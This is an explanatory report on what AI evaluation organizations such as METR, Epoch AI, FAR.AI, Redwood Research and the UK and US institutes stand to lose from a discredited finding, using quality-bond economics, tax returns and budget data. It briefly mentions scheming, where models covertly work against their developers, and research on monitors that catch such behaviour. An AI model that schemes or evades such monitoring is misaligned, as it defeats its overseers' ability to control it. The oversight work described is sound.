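# What AI evaluation organizations stand to lose from a discredited finding

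## How reputation could keep an evaluator honest

An AI evaluation organization, or evaluator, tests advanced AI models that other organizations built, or reviews the builders' claims about the models' safety. The companies that build and release these models, called developers, also run their own tests. But developers earn money by releasing models early, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this conflict of interest puts safety teams under pressure to narrow what they examine or sign off too soon to meet a launch date.

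Outside evaluators have no launch date to protect, but they need income and they need the developer to give them access, so nobody should take their independence for granted either. One reason to trust them anyway is that they have a reputation to lose. If people learned that an evaluator had cleared a dangerous model, funders, developers and governments might stop using it. The strength of this reason depends on how much the evaluator would lose, how likely anyone is to find out, and what it would gain by distorting the result. In 1981, economists worked out how to state this kind of argument precisely for consumer goods and company accounts.

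### Who does the testing and what they report

Evaluators take several legal forms. METR is a nonprofit that studies, among other things, how far models can act on their own. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which AI models covertly work against their developers in pursuit of goals nobody intended. The consulting company Accenture entered the field in 2026. The UK and US governments also run testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and reports that it has begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's.

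An evaluator's finding is its conclusion about a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. METR's page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve in partnership with a developer and three, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement. Developers may not always welcome a finding. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

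Readers often cannot check a finding against its evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Outside readers still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

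The developer decides whether to deploy a model, delay it, restrict it or shelve it. Developers often cite outside results in a system card, the document that describes a new model's behaviour and risks. Brundage and colleagues note that tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. But Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the developer largely controls what outsiders assess, who does the assessing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

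A finding also has less influence when it comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before launch. By then, a delay is expensive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators inside the company may not achieve much if their findings have little effect on decisions. Because evaluators can't compel anyone to act, they have influence only to the extent that people believe them.

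### How a finding comes to be discredited

A discredited finding is one widely known to be wrong, biased or improperly produced. Evidence of one of these failures is not necessarily evidence of another.

A finding is wrong when the evaluator reports that a model lacks an ability, tendency or weakness it has, or that it has one it lacks. Even careful and honest evaluators will produce some wrong findings. These can be hard to identify, because a finding covers one version of a model in one setting. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to record the version, the permitted uses, the safeguards in scope and whatever the review left out, with a fresh assessment after an update. An evaluator that recorded all this can fairly answer, after an accident, that the developer had since changed the model. Without the record, people may never settle whether the finding was wrong. False alarms are probably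 even harder to expose, because if a developer shelves a model in response to a finding, few people will ever learn that the model was harmless.

A finding is biased if the evaluator's interests swayed it, even if it happens to be true. Outsiders are more likely to learn of bias from contracts, payments and former staff than from the model's behavior. Brundage and colleagues see a potential conflict of interest because evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for funding. They also report that evaluators and developers typically work under confidential contracts with individually negotiated terms, so the evidence that would expose bias is scarce.

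Some tests are bad. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) may have leaked into the model's training data, or may measure something other than the risk in question. The results of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weak points, vary with the skill of the attackers. Brundage and colleagues find these problems in current practice. A bad test can still give the right answer. Other researchers can expose a bad test by repeating it, without waiting for an accident, if the developer gives them the access they need.

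### The quality bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, a firm sells something whose quality buyers cannot judge before they pay. It can make the good version, or make the cheapest version and sell it at the good version's price. If it cheats, buyers tell one another, so by the next period they all know and none trusts the firm's promises again.

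The threat of losing customers is not enough on its own. Where competition has pushed the price down to cost, an honest firm earns no surplus on its future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it cheats. The threat works only if the price is far enough above the costs the firm could recover by shutting down that the future surplus, discounted to the present, exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler write the condition as a ratio. One period's surplus from cheating, divided by one period's surplus from honesty, must be less than (1 + r)/r, where r is the interest rate. At 5 percent the limit is 21, so a firm stays honest as long as the surplus from one period of cheating is less than 21 times the surplus from one period of honest trade.

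A surplus like that attracts rivals. They cannot undercut the price, since buyers would take a lower price as a sign of lower quality, so they compete by spending on things that are worth little to anyone else, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. The firm ends up earning only a normal return on this spending, but it still has a great deal to lose, because it cannot recover the money if its customers leave. Klein and Leffler call this brand-name capital a hostage and compare it to collateral. It is also called a quality bond, meaning value that a seller forfeits if people catch it being dishonest or careless.

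Linda DeAngelo applied the idea to auditors in two papers, which Simunic and Stein (1986) describe and criticize in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first year costs the most. Firms competing for the contract bid below that first-year cost and recover the money later by charging fees above cost. Each established client is therefore worth a surplus that the auditor loses if the client leaves. This weakens the auditor's independence from any single client, because the client can threaten to leave. But an auditor that bends the rules for one client risks losing the surplus from all its others, and that total surplus is the collateral bond, so large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown empirically that the learning curve, on which the whole mechanism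 depends, is significant.

Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) also treats the spread of fee income across clients as the main component of an auditor's private incentives. This doesn't fit AI well because only a few developers work at the frontier. An evaluator that offends one of them may lose a large share of the available work, and it has few other clients whose trust could outweigh the loss.

Klein and Leffler's model also assumes that buyers know which firm made what they bought. When they don't, the damage from poor quality falls on the whole industry, and no single firm has much reason to avoid it. This assumption can fail for AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that system cards sometimes leave outside evaluators unnamed, and an evaluator nobody can identify has no reputation at stake in its findings.

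The model also depends on no one knowing when the firm will make its last sale. If everyone knows, the firm will cheat on that sale, buyers will foresee this, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier sale, back to the first. An uncertain end date can prevent this. An evaluator that knows its main grant will stop next year is uncomfortably close to being a firm with a known last sale.

A developer that invites an evaluator in may be content with a lenient test, whereas in the simple model the people who pay are the ones who suffer from poor quality. The developer has a selfish reason to want a strict test only if someone else, such as a large customer, an insurer or a regulator, would refuse to believe a lenient one.

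### The honesty condition

Four quantities are enough to state the argument for an evaluator. Its franchise value, V, is the present value of the future income above cost that it earns because people trust it. The exposure probability, p, is the chance that people later recognize a wrong finding as wrong. The loss share, L, is the fraction of V that disappears once a finding is discredited. The temptation, G, is whatever the evaluator gains by shading the finding, that is, by making it more agreeable than the evidence allows. An evaluator that cares only about its own income stays honest if

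p × L × V ≥ G

Klein and Leffler's simple model is the special case in which p and L both equal one, because every buyer learns of the cheating and leaves. They acknowledge that cheating is more profitable when information spreads poorly among buyers, when new buyers who don't know about past cheating keep arriving, or when buyers forget.

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator has a franchise worth $60 million, that a wrong finding has a one in ten chance of being exposed, and that exposure would destroy half of the franchise's value. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $60 million, or $3 million, so the evaluator would refuse $2 million to soften a finding but accept $4 million. If heavy redaction cut the chance of exposure to 2 percent, the expected loss would fall to $600,000, even though the evaluator's reputation was unchanged. At the original odds, the evaluator would need a franchise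 worth $200 million to resist a $10 million offer.

The formula slightly overstates how much the bond deters shading, because honest findings get discredited too. Suppose that a shaded finding has a 10 percent chance of being discredited and an honest one has a 4 percent chance, through bad luck or a flaw in the test. Honesty then lowers the risk by only six percentage points, so the expected loss that deters shading is $1.8 million. The full $3 million would deter it if funders and governments could tell bias from honest error and punished only bias. Dropping an evaluator just as readily for bad luck weakens its reason to be honest. Financial auditing draws a sharp line between error and fraud, and Brundage and colleagues consider the distinction relevant to AI.

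G may be a renewed contract, early access to the next model, or the goodwill of people whom the evaluator's staff meet every week, but it is seldom a bribe. An evaluator whose donors worry a great deal about AI could also gain from making a model sound more dangerous than it is, and the condition applies to that gain too.

### Shading and care

An honest evaluator may still miss things. According to Simunic and Stein, DeAngelo's second paper defined audit quality as the market's assessment of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. An auditor needs honesty to report a breach, but also care to discover it, which takes time and money. Whether an evaluator will take enough care depends on a different comparison from whether it will be honest.

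The bond needed to deter shading depends on the size of the temptation, as described above, but the bond needed to motivate enough care depends on the public harm that more care would prevent. Suppose the evaluator in the example could spend another $500,000 on testing and so cut its chance of missing a dangerous ability by five percentage points. If a miss costs the evaluator $3 million in expectation, the extra testing would save it only $150,000, less than the testing costs. Now suppose that a miss would also lead to $1 billion of public harm, which the developer would have prevented if warned. The same testing would then be worth $50 million to everyone else.

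An evaluator can easily satisfy the honesty condition and never soften a finding, yet still test far less than the public would want, even if nobody offers it anything to do so. This is because it bears only a small part of the harm its mistakes cause. Its bond may be large compared with a consulting fee but tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. Simunic and Stein complained of a related gap in auditing theory, where they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague.

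### Evaluators without owners

Klein and Leffler assume managers who maximize wealth and place "no value on honesty per se". In their model, the surplus belongs to someone who is worse off if it is lost, but a nonprofit has no owners to lose profits. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens (units of model use). If V means income above cost, and grants do no more than cover costs, then V is close to zero and the formula implies that a nonprofit would shade a finding for almost nothing, which is hard to believe.

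People in a nonprofit can lose their jobs, their access, their influence over what developers do, and the work itself, but the formula leaves these losses out. V therefore has to represent something broader, roughly the value that leaders and funders place on activities that would end if nobody believed the organization any more. Grant income is a usable proxy for this value but not a measure of it. State institutes raise the same difficulty because they are publicly funded and have no profits to lose.

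Klein and Leffler distinguish between what a firm can salvage and what it cannot. An evaluation organization can salvage little from a spoiled reputation, because it is worth little to anyone else. But AI developers hire for much the same skills that the organization's engineers have, so the staff may lose much less than the organization does.

A mission also changes what evaluators stand to gain from a dishonest finding. People who took the job to reduce the risks of AI may not need to have their reputation at stake to keep them from lying. But they may also believe that their presence inside a developer makes everyone safer, and the wish to keep that access might tempt them to soften the wording of a finding even if no one profits financially.

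## Philanthropic grants to nonprofit evaluators

Several of the best-known evaluators get most of their funding from donations. They include METR; SecureBio, a biosecurity group; Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks; FAR.AI, which attacks models to find their weaknesses and also runs workshops and fellowships; and Redwood Research, which studies how a developer could catch a model that is working against it. If one of them published a finding that was later discredited, the money most at risk would be its next grant.

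### How an evaluator lives on grants

A large grant usually starts as a commitment to pay a stated sum, often in instalments over several years. The donor may attach conditions, such as a milestone the evaluator must reach before the next instalment. An unrestricted grant can pay for anything within the evaluator's mission, while a restricted one must go to a named project or period. Small gifts tend to be unrestricted. METR's *Why donate?*, for instance, directs donors to a giving platform that passes their money on in batches with no restrictions. When a grant runs out, the evaluator asks for a renewal. If the renewal is late or never comes, the evaluator relies on reserves left over from earlier years.

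Donors can't take back money the evaluator has spent, and they can rarely reclaim its reserves. They may be able to withhold a conditional instalment. But they can refuse a renewal for any reason, so most of the punishment for a discredited finding would come when the current grants end. At 5 percent interest, a dollar lost three years from now is worth about 86 cents today, so the delay itself hardly weakens the deterrent. A bigger problem is that the people who wrote the finding may have left by then, and the donors may have forgotten it.

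Long grant commitments also protect honest evaluators. An evaluator with three years of promised funding can publish a finding that annoys a developer, or one of its own donors, and still pay its staff.

Short project grants give less of this protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which looks at AI evaluation in Africa, argues that project money can pay for a good individual evaluation but is poorly suited to maintaining a permanent capacity to evaluate. An evaluator needs steadier funding to follow a model through its updates and build expertise over years. An evaluator funded one project at a time also has less future income to lose.

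### What the tax returns show

Most US nonprofits must file Form 990, a yearly return that the public can read. The lines that matter most here are revenue, expenses and net assets. Revenue is what the organization took in during the year. For many charities this includes firm promises of future money, so a three-year grant can appear all at once in the first year. Expenses are the year's costs. Net assets are what the organization owns minus what it owes at the end of the year. They give only a rough idea of its reserves, because some of the total may be restricted or may be promises that donors have yet to pay.

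ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's 2024 tax return, lists revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. The surplus and the year-end net assets are both $5.4 million, so METR must have started the year with no net assets of its own. It had been part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, until December 2023. Contributions made up 99.7 percent of revenue, and investment income made up the rest. METR reported no revenue from program services, the category where fees for evaluations would normally appear. About half of its spending went to pay. At the 2024 rate of spending, the net assets would have covered eight months.

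The figures for the other four are on ProPublica (*Redwood Research Group Inc*), Impala (*SECUREBIO INC*) and Siviq (*Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* and FAR.AI's return).

| Evaluator | Revenue, 2024 | Expenses, 2024 | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | $8.2 million | $5.4 million |
| FAR.AI | $24.3 million | $8.6 million | $15.7 million |
| SecureBio | $7.3 million | $4.3 million | $3.1 million |
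| Redwood Research | $22,060 | $2.9 million | –$2.9 million |
| Epoch AI | $180,010 | $84,231 | $95,779 |

FAR.AI had the deepest reserves. Its net assets of $22.5 million would have covered 31 months of spending at the 2024 rate, though it has since set out to double its research staff. SecureBio's revenue rose by 70 percent in a year. Contributions made up 93 percent of that revenue, and income from services rose from about $19,000 to $326,000.

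The Epoch AI row is misleading. Epoch lists a single grant of $4.1 million for April 2024, yet its return for that year shows only $180,010 in revenue. It was Epoch's first return, and another charity was probably still receiving most of the money. New nonprofits often begin as a project inside an established charity that handles their funds. FAR.AI did so for most of 2022, according to *We are committed to transparency*, the page where it publishes its filings.

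The returns are also out of date by the time anyone can read them. Epoch signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and at the end of 2026 the 2024 figures are still the latest for all five organizations. The public copy of Form 990 also usually omits donors' names. Researchers can identify some donors through the returns of grantmaking foundations, which must list the recipients of their grants.

### Redwood's missing revenue

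Redwood Research reported revenue of $13.9 million in 2021, $12.0 million in 2022, $10.0 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the last figure as a warning about evaluators that depend on one funding channel, noting that contributions stopped while the work continued.

The returns support a milder reading. In 2021 Redwood took in $13.9 million but spent only $2.3 million, so its income already did not track its needs. At the end of 2024 it still had $6.5 million in net assets, enough for 27 months at that year's spending. The commentary also says Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. That fall took one year, and about two-thirds of it matched a drop in what Redwood owed, from $3.7 million to $63,000, so net assets fell by only $1.8 million.

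Redwood shrank, and its expenses fell 77 percent between 2023 and 2024, perhaps partly because it had earlier also run Constellation, a shared workspace whose head of operations was on Redwood's payroll in 2022. The returns don't link the missing grants to a discredited finding, but the case shows that an evaluator with reserves can survive a year with almost no grant income. In October 2026 a Redwood employee was working with METR inside OpenAI, testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

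### METR's donors and the money it refuses

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of major donors that TED, the conference organization, brings together. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, more than its total revenue for 2024, so at least part of the award can't have counted as income that year.

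A year later, METR was seeking more funding. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026: assessing risk across the industry, measuring what models can do, and studying how well automated monitors catch bad behavior. On August 14, 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, nearly five times the roughly $15 million it had asked for. If donors pay this over three years, it comes to about $24 million a year, close to three times what METR spent in 2024.

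Some of the growth has gone into permanent costs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors' support, among other things, for new researchers, a chief operating officer and the conversion of some contractors to full-time staff. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR competes for the same people as AI developers, where pay is rising steeply. A payroll like that is hard to sustain for long on reserves alone.

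METR names many of its donors. Besides the Audacious Project, they include:

- foundations: Sijbrandij, Pew, Schmidt Sciences, Packard, LaCentra-Sumerlin, Astralis and Expa.org
- pooled funds and recommenders: Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- individuals: people from the trading firm Jane Street, David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field and Steve Newman
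- one government body, the UK's AI Security Institute

A small part of METR's income also comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't disclose how much each named donor gave, and it says it has many other donors. Its donor list may have deliberate gaps, because METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects it sorts into six levels of secrecy. So outsiders can't work out how much METR would lose if any one donor left.

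METR takes no money from AI companies, and it also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its earlier rule was less strict. In a fundraising post, METR's *FYI*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The post dates from 2025, since a reply under it refers to the Audacious award as coming "last year". METR adopted the stricter rule after that post and by the second half of 2026. The donation page that states the rule also features a METR report from May 2026.

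The new rule costs METR a large potential source of income. It had been prepared to let employees of AI companies, who often care about AI risk and have money to give, supply almost half its budget. Giving up that income makes METR's independence more credible. But the published wording covers only current employees, so it doesn't exclude a former employee or an investor who owns shares in a developer. An employee's gift to a pooled fund might also still reach METR if the employee had no say in where it went.

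### How few donors there are

The broadest study of evaluators' funding is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers examined 75 public system cards for advanced models and identified the organization that ran each cited evaluation and that organization's funders. Developers had run 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 run by others, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators worked with multiple developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

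The researchers then found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurring. That test is easy to pass because funders specialize, and in any small field a few of them will support most of the organizations. The result also doesn't show whether an evaluator would survive losing its main funder. The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it might omit a developer's private contract with an evaluator.

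For a single evaluator, Epoch AI gives the clearest picture. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, most with dates and amounts. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy:

| Date | Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI | Stated purpose, if narrower than general support |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | |
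| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | |

Coefficient Giving's grants add up to $47.8 million, about 96 percent of the money listed on the page. The other amounts, about $2.2 million in total, come from donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. The page also lists paid work, including for AI developers, without giving amounts. Even with that income, Epoch would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving lost faith in it.

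FAR.AI presents its funding as more varied. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced the commitments received during 2025 and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others as principal supporters. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles grants from foundations' tax returns, records $15.4 million for 2025, of which $14.4 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust runs donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts that the trust makes in its own name, so the record doesn't show whether the $14.4 million came from one person or several.

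SecureBio's known funding is less concentrated in a single donor. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* records $4.6 million for 2023 and 2024, of which about 42 percent came from Good Ventures, 25 percent from the Aphorism Foundation and 19 percent from Founders Pledge. But SecureBio reported $11.1 million in contributions over those two years, so this record omits most of what it received.

An evaluator's funding can be less secure than its number of donors suggests. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, also provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. The bulletin calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder in AI safety "by far". Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes recommendations. People at these organizations know one another and read much of the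 same research. If they decided an evaluator was unreliable, it could lose several apparently separate grants at once.

Of the five, METR probably depends least on a single donor. It does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors, and many of the Audacious Project's backers, such as MacKenzie Scott and the Gates Foundation, mostly fund other causes. In 2024 the project also backed work on school meals and the Great Barrier Reef. Donors like these are less likely to follow opinion among AI safety funders, and less likely to notice a flawed evaluation unless it gets into the news.

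### Donors with a stake in developers

Some of the largest donors have invested in the companies whose models these organizations test. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in 2021, worth $124 million, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn has given to Epoch AI directly and has supplied much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI. An early stake in Anthropic would be worth a great deal now if its owner kept it.

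Personal ties also link Open Philanthropy to Redwood Research and METR. Holden Karnofsky, who helped create Open Philanthropy, was a director of Redwood until November 2023 and later joined Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was on Redwood's board until August 2024 and is now on METR's technical staff.

Developers' money can also reach evaluators through an intermediary. One of FAR.AI's principal supporters is the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit AI developers and charities acting on their behalf to 10 percent of its yearly total. Whether the AI Safety Fund counts as such a charity is a matter of judgment. Epoch AI has a small financial stake in the industry because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that gains on these stocks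 will give it more capacity in the scenarios where its work matters most.

It's harder to say which way these ties would bias a finding. A donor with shares in Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer good news about Anthropic's models. But many of the same donors give because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they may respond more warmly to bad news. METR's experience in 2026 is some evidence against the first concern, because it published a critical review of Anthropic's argument about automated research in May, in the middle of the six months in which it raised $71 million. That doesn't rule out the possibility that donors would have been less patient with an evaluator that kept reporting little to worry about.

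### What a grantmaker would do after a discredited finding

Epoch AI, FAR.AI and METR have each described a grant as a "vote of confidence". Donors have confidence in different things, so a discredited evaluation would not necessarily lead them all to stop giving. Some of FAR.AI's money pays for fellowships and workshops, and one of Epoch's grants pays for a tracker of data centers. These activities would not be much less useful if an evaluation were discredited.

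Epoch AI's experience is the closest thing to a real test of whether donors withdraw support. In January 2025, critics attacked Epoch for being slow to disclose that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. In March, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. In April it gave $8.5 million in general support, about twice its grant of a year earlier, and in October 2026 it gave another $22.7 million. Epoch seems to have lost almost none of this donor's funding over this failure.

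This case is limited evidence. The dispute was about disclosure, and nobody had shown that Epoch had missed a dangerous ability in a model. Coefficient Giving may have largely settled the April grant before the dispute began. The grants may also cover different numbers of years, and funding for AI safety was growing, so Epoch might have received more without the dispute. Still, the donor that supplied nearly all of Epoch's grants kept funding it after a public embarrassment, and the $70,000 suggests that the donor preferred to pay to fix the problem.

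It would often be sensible for a grantmaker to keep funding an evaluator after a discredited finding. As Brundage and colleagues observe, there are only a few specialized private evaluators, so a grantmaker that dropped one would have trouble finding a replacement. An expert grantmaker can also investigate what went wrong and treat an honest error more gently than a concealed payment. But then an evaluator may expect to be forgiven for testing too little, as long as it wasn't dishonest.

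Donors from outside the field might react more harshly than those within it. They rely more on an evaluator's reputation than on their own reading of its reports, and they have plenty of other causes to support. An evaluator like METR could lose more from a widely publicized wrong finding if a larger share of its money came from such donors.

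## Government budgets and contracts

Governments pay for AI evaluation by running institutes that test models and by giving contracts or grants to outside evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction about who should design the tests. A government can design them alone, work with a contractor, fund a third party through grants, or leave the design to the AI developer.

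A state institute answers to ministers and legislators rather than to donors or paying clients. Those officials may want things from it other than accurate findings.

### What Britain and the United States spend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In 2026 the US government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the budget papers use the older name.

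The best-known British figure, £240 million, covers four years, while American appropriations cover one year, so the two budgets are easy to misread side by side.

| Institute | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned |
| AISI | £240 million (£60 million a year) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned |
| AISI | £120 million extra | Not stated | Announced October 2026 |
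| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Appropriated |
| CAISI | $27 million | Fiscal year 2027 | Requested |

The first two rows come from DSIT's research and development plans, under which AISI's budget would fall by 9 percent in 2026 and then stay flat until 2030. The figure for the extra money comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise AISI's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) said AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

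CAISI's budget is much smaller, at about one-eighth of AISI's yearly budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. CAISI can receive "up to $10,000,000" of this, according to the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Even that maximum is only a little more than METR spent in 2024.

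In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the White House requests $16 million and 34 positions for CAISI on top of its $11 million base. The submission doesn't give a separate count of CAISI's existing positions, but NIST's whole AI program had 93 in 2026. In June 2026, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the planned total as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update* and showed that Congress was still working on the bill. The new fiscal year began in October, but in November ABC News was still reporting CAISI's funding as $10 million a year.

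The same submission would cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and its only program increase is for CAISI. The stated aim of the extra money is to speed up American AI innovation and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $5 million of it would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values".

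### No power to compel

AISI is a research organization, not a regulator. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That October, Lloyd answered a question about binding regulatory functions by describing AISI's commitment to scientific research (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

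AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. DSIT reports that it has access agreements with the major frontier developers. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that AISI is "very well respected by developers" and "that is why it has early access".

If the minister is right, AISI could keep its full budget and still have little to test if it lost the respect of developers. Developers may respect an evaluator because it is competent, or because its findings cause them little trouble. Missing a dangerous ability might damage AISI's standing with the public much more than with the company that wanted to release the model. A correct finding that delayed a profitable release could hurt its standing more with the company.

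CAISI depends on cooperation too. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In September 2026 President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor this. A bill drafted in June 2026 would have CAISI license private evaluators, which CAISI doesn't do now.

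Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a few companies. State institutes are only a partial exception.

### What a state institute can lose

An institute has no profits or owners, so a discredited finding can harm it in other ways. Legislators can cut its appropriation. A minister can replace its head, narrow its mandate or give its interesting work to another office. The institute can still formally exist after any of these, so its budget is a poor measure of what it could lose.

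Staff can also leave. The planned CAISI posts for research and evaluation scientists pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, and AI developers compete for the same people. The AI Security Institute's website lists leaders who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they could presumably go back. An institute whose work nobody believed would struggle to keep such people, since many of them took the job for its influence.

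These losses would hurt the people who run an institute, so in principle they could deter bad work as a quality bond does, but only if bad work makes the losses more likely. The actual history of CAISI and AISI is therefore more informative than a list of possible losses.

### What changed at CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its name changed again in 2026 to include "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

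Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026 and left in less than a week. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that the administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was then in conflict, according to the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a public reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

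CAISI also lost influence to other parts of the government. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the market, then lifted the order by the end of the month. Sizov notes that CAISI did not play a central role in that episode and was not among the federal bodies named in Gold Eagle, a White House program for coordinating the response to software vulnerabilities.

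Then CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely models were performing. In August, members of Congress began asking why. NIST had aimed to publish eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

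No public account connects any of this with a wrong finding. The only explanation for a director's removal concerns where he used to work. This doesn't show that a discredited finding would do CAISI no harm, because the record contains no clear case of one. The halt in publication also makes a future case less likely, because outsiders can't discredit a finding they never see. It therefore lowers p in the honesty condition, whatever the reason for the halt.

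*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urges appropriators to fund NIST's AI testing fully, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent public evaluator, but CAISI is in an awkward position when a company it tests lobbies for its budget.

### What changed at AISI

There has been less upheaval in Britain. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute. The ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) presented its work as part of safeguarding national security. As in the United States, the institute's mandate changed after the government did, but the British institute kept its funding.

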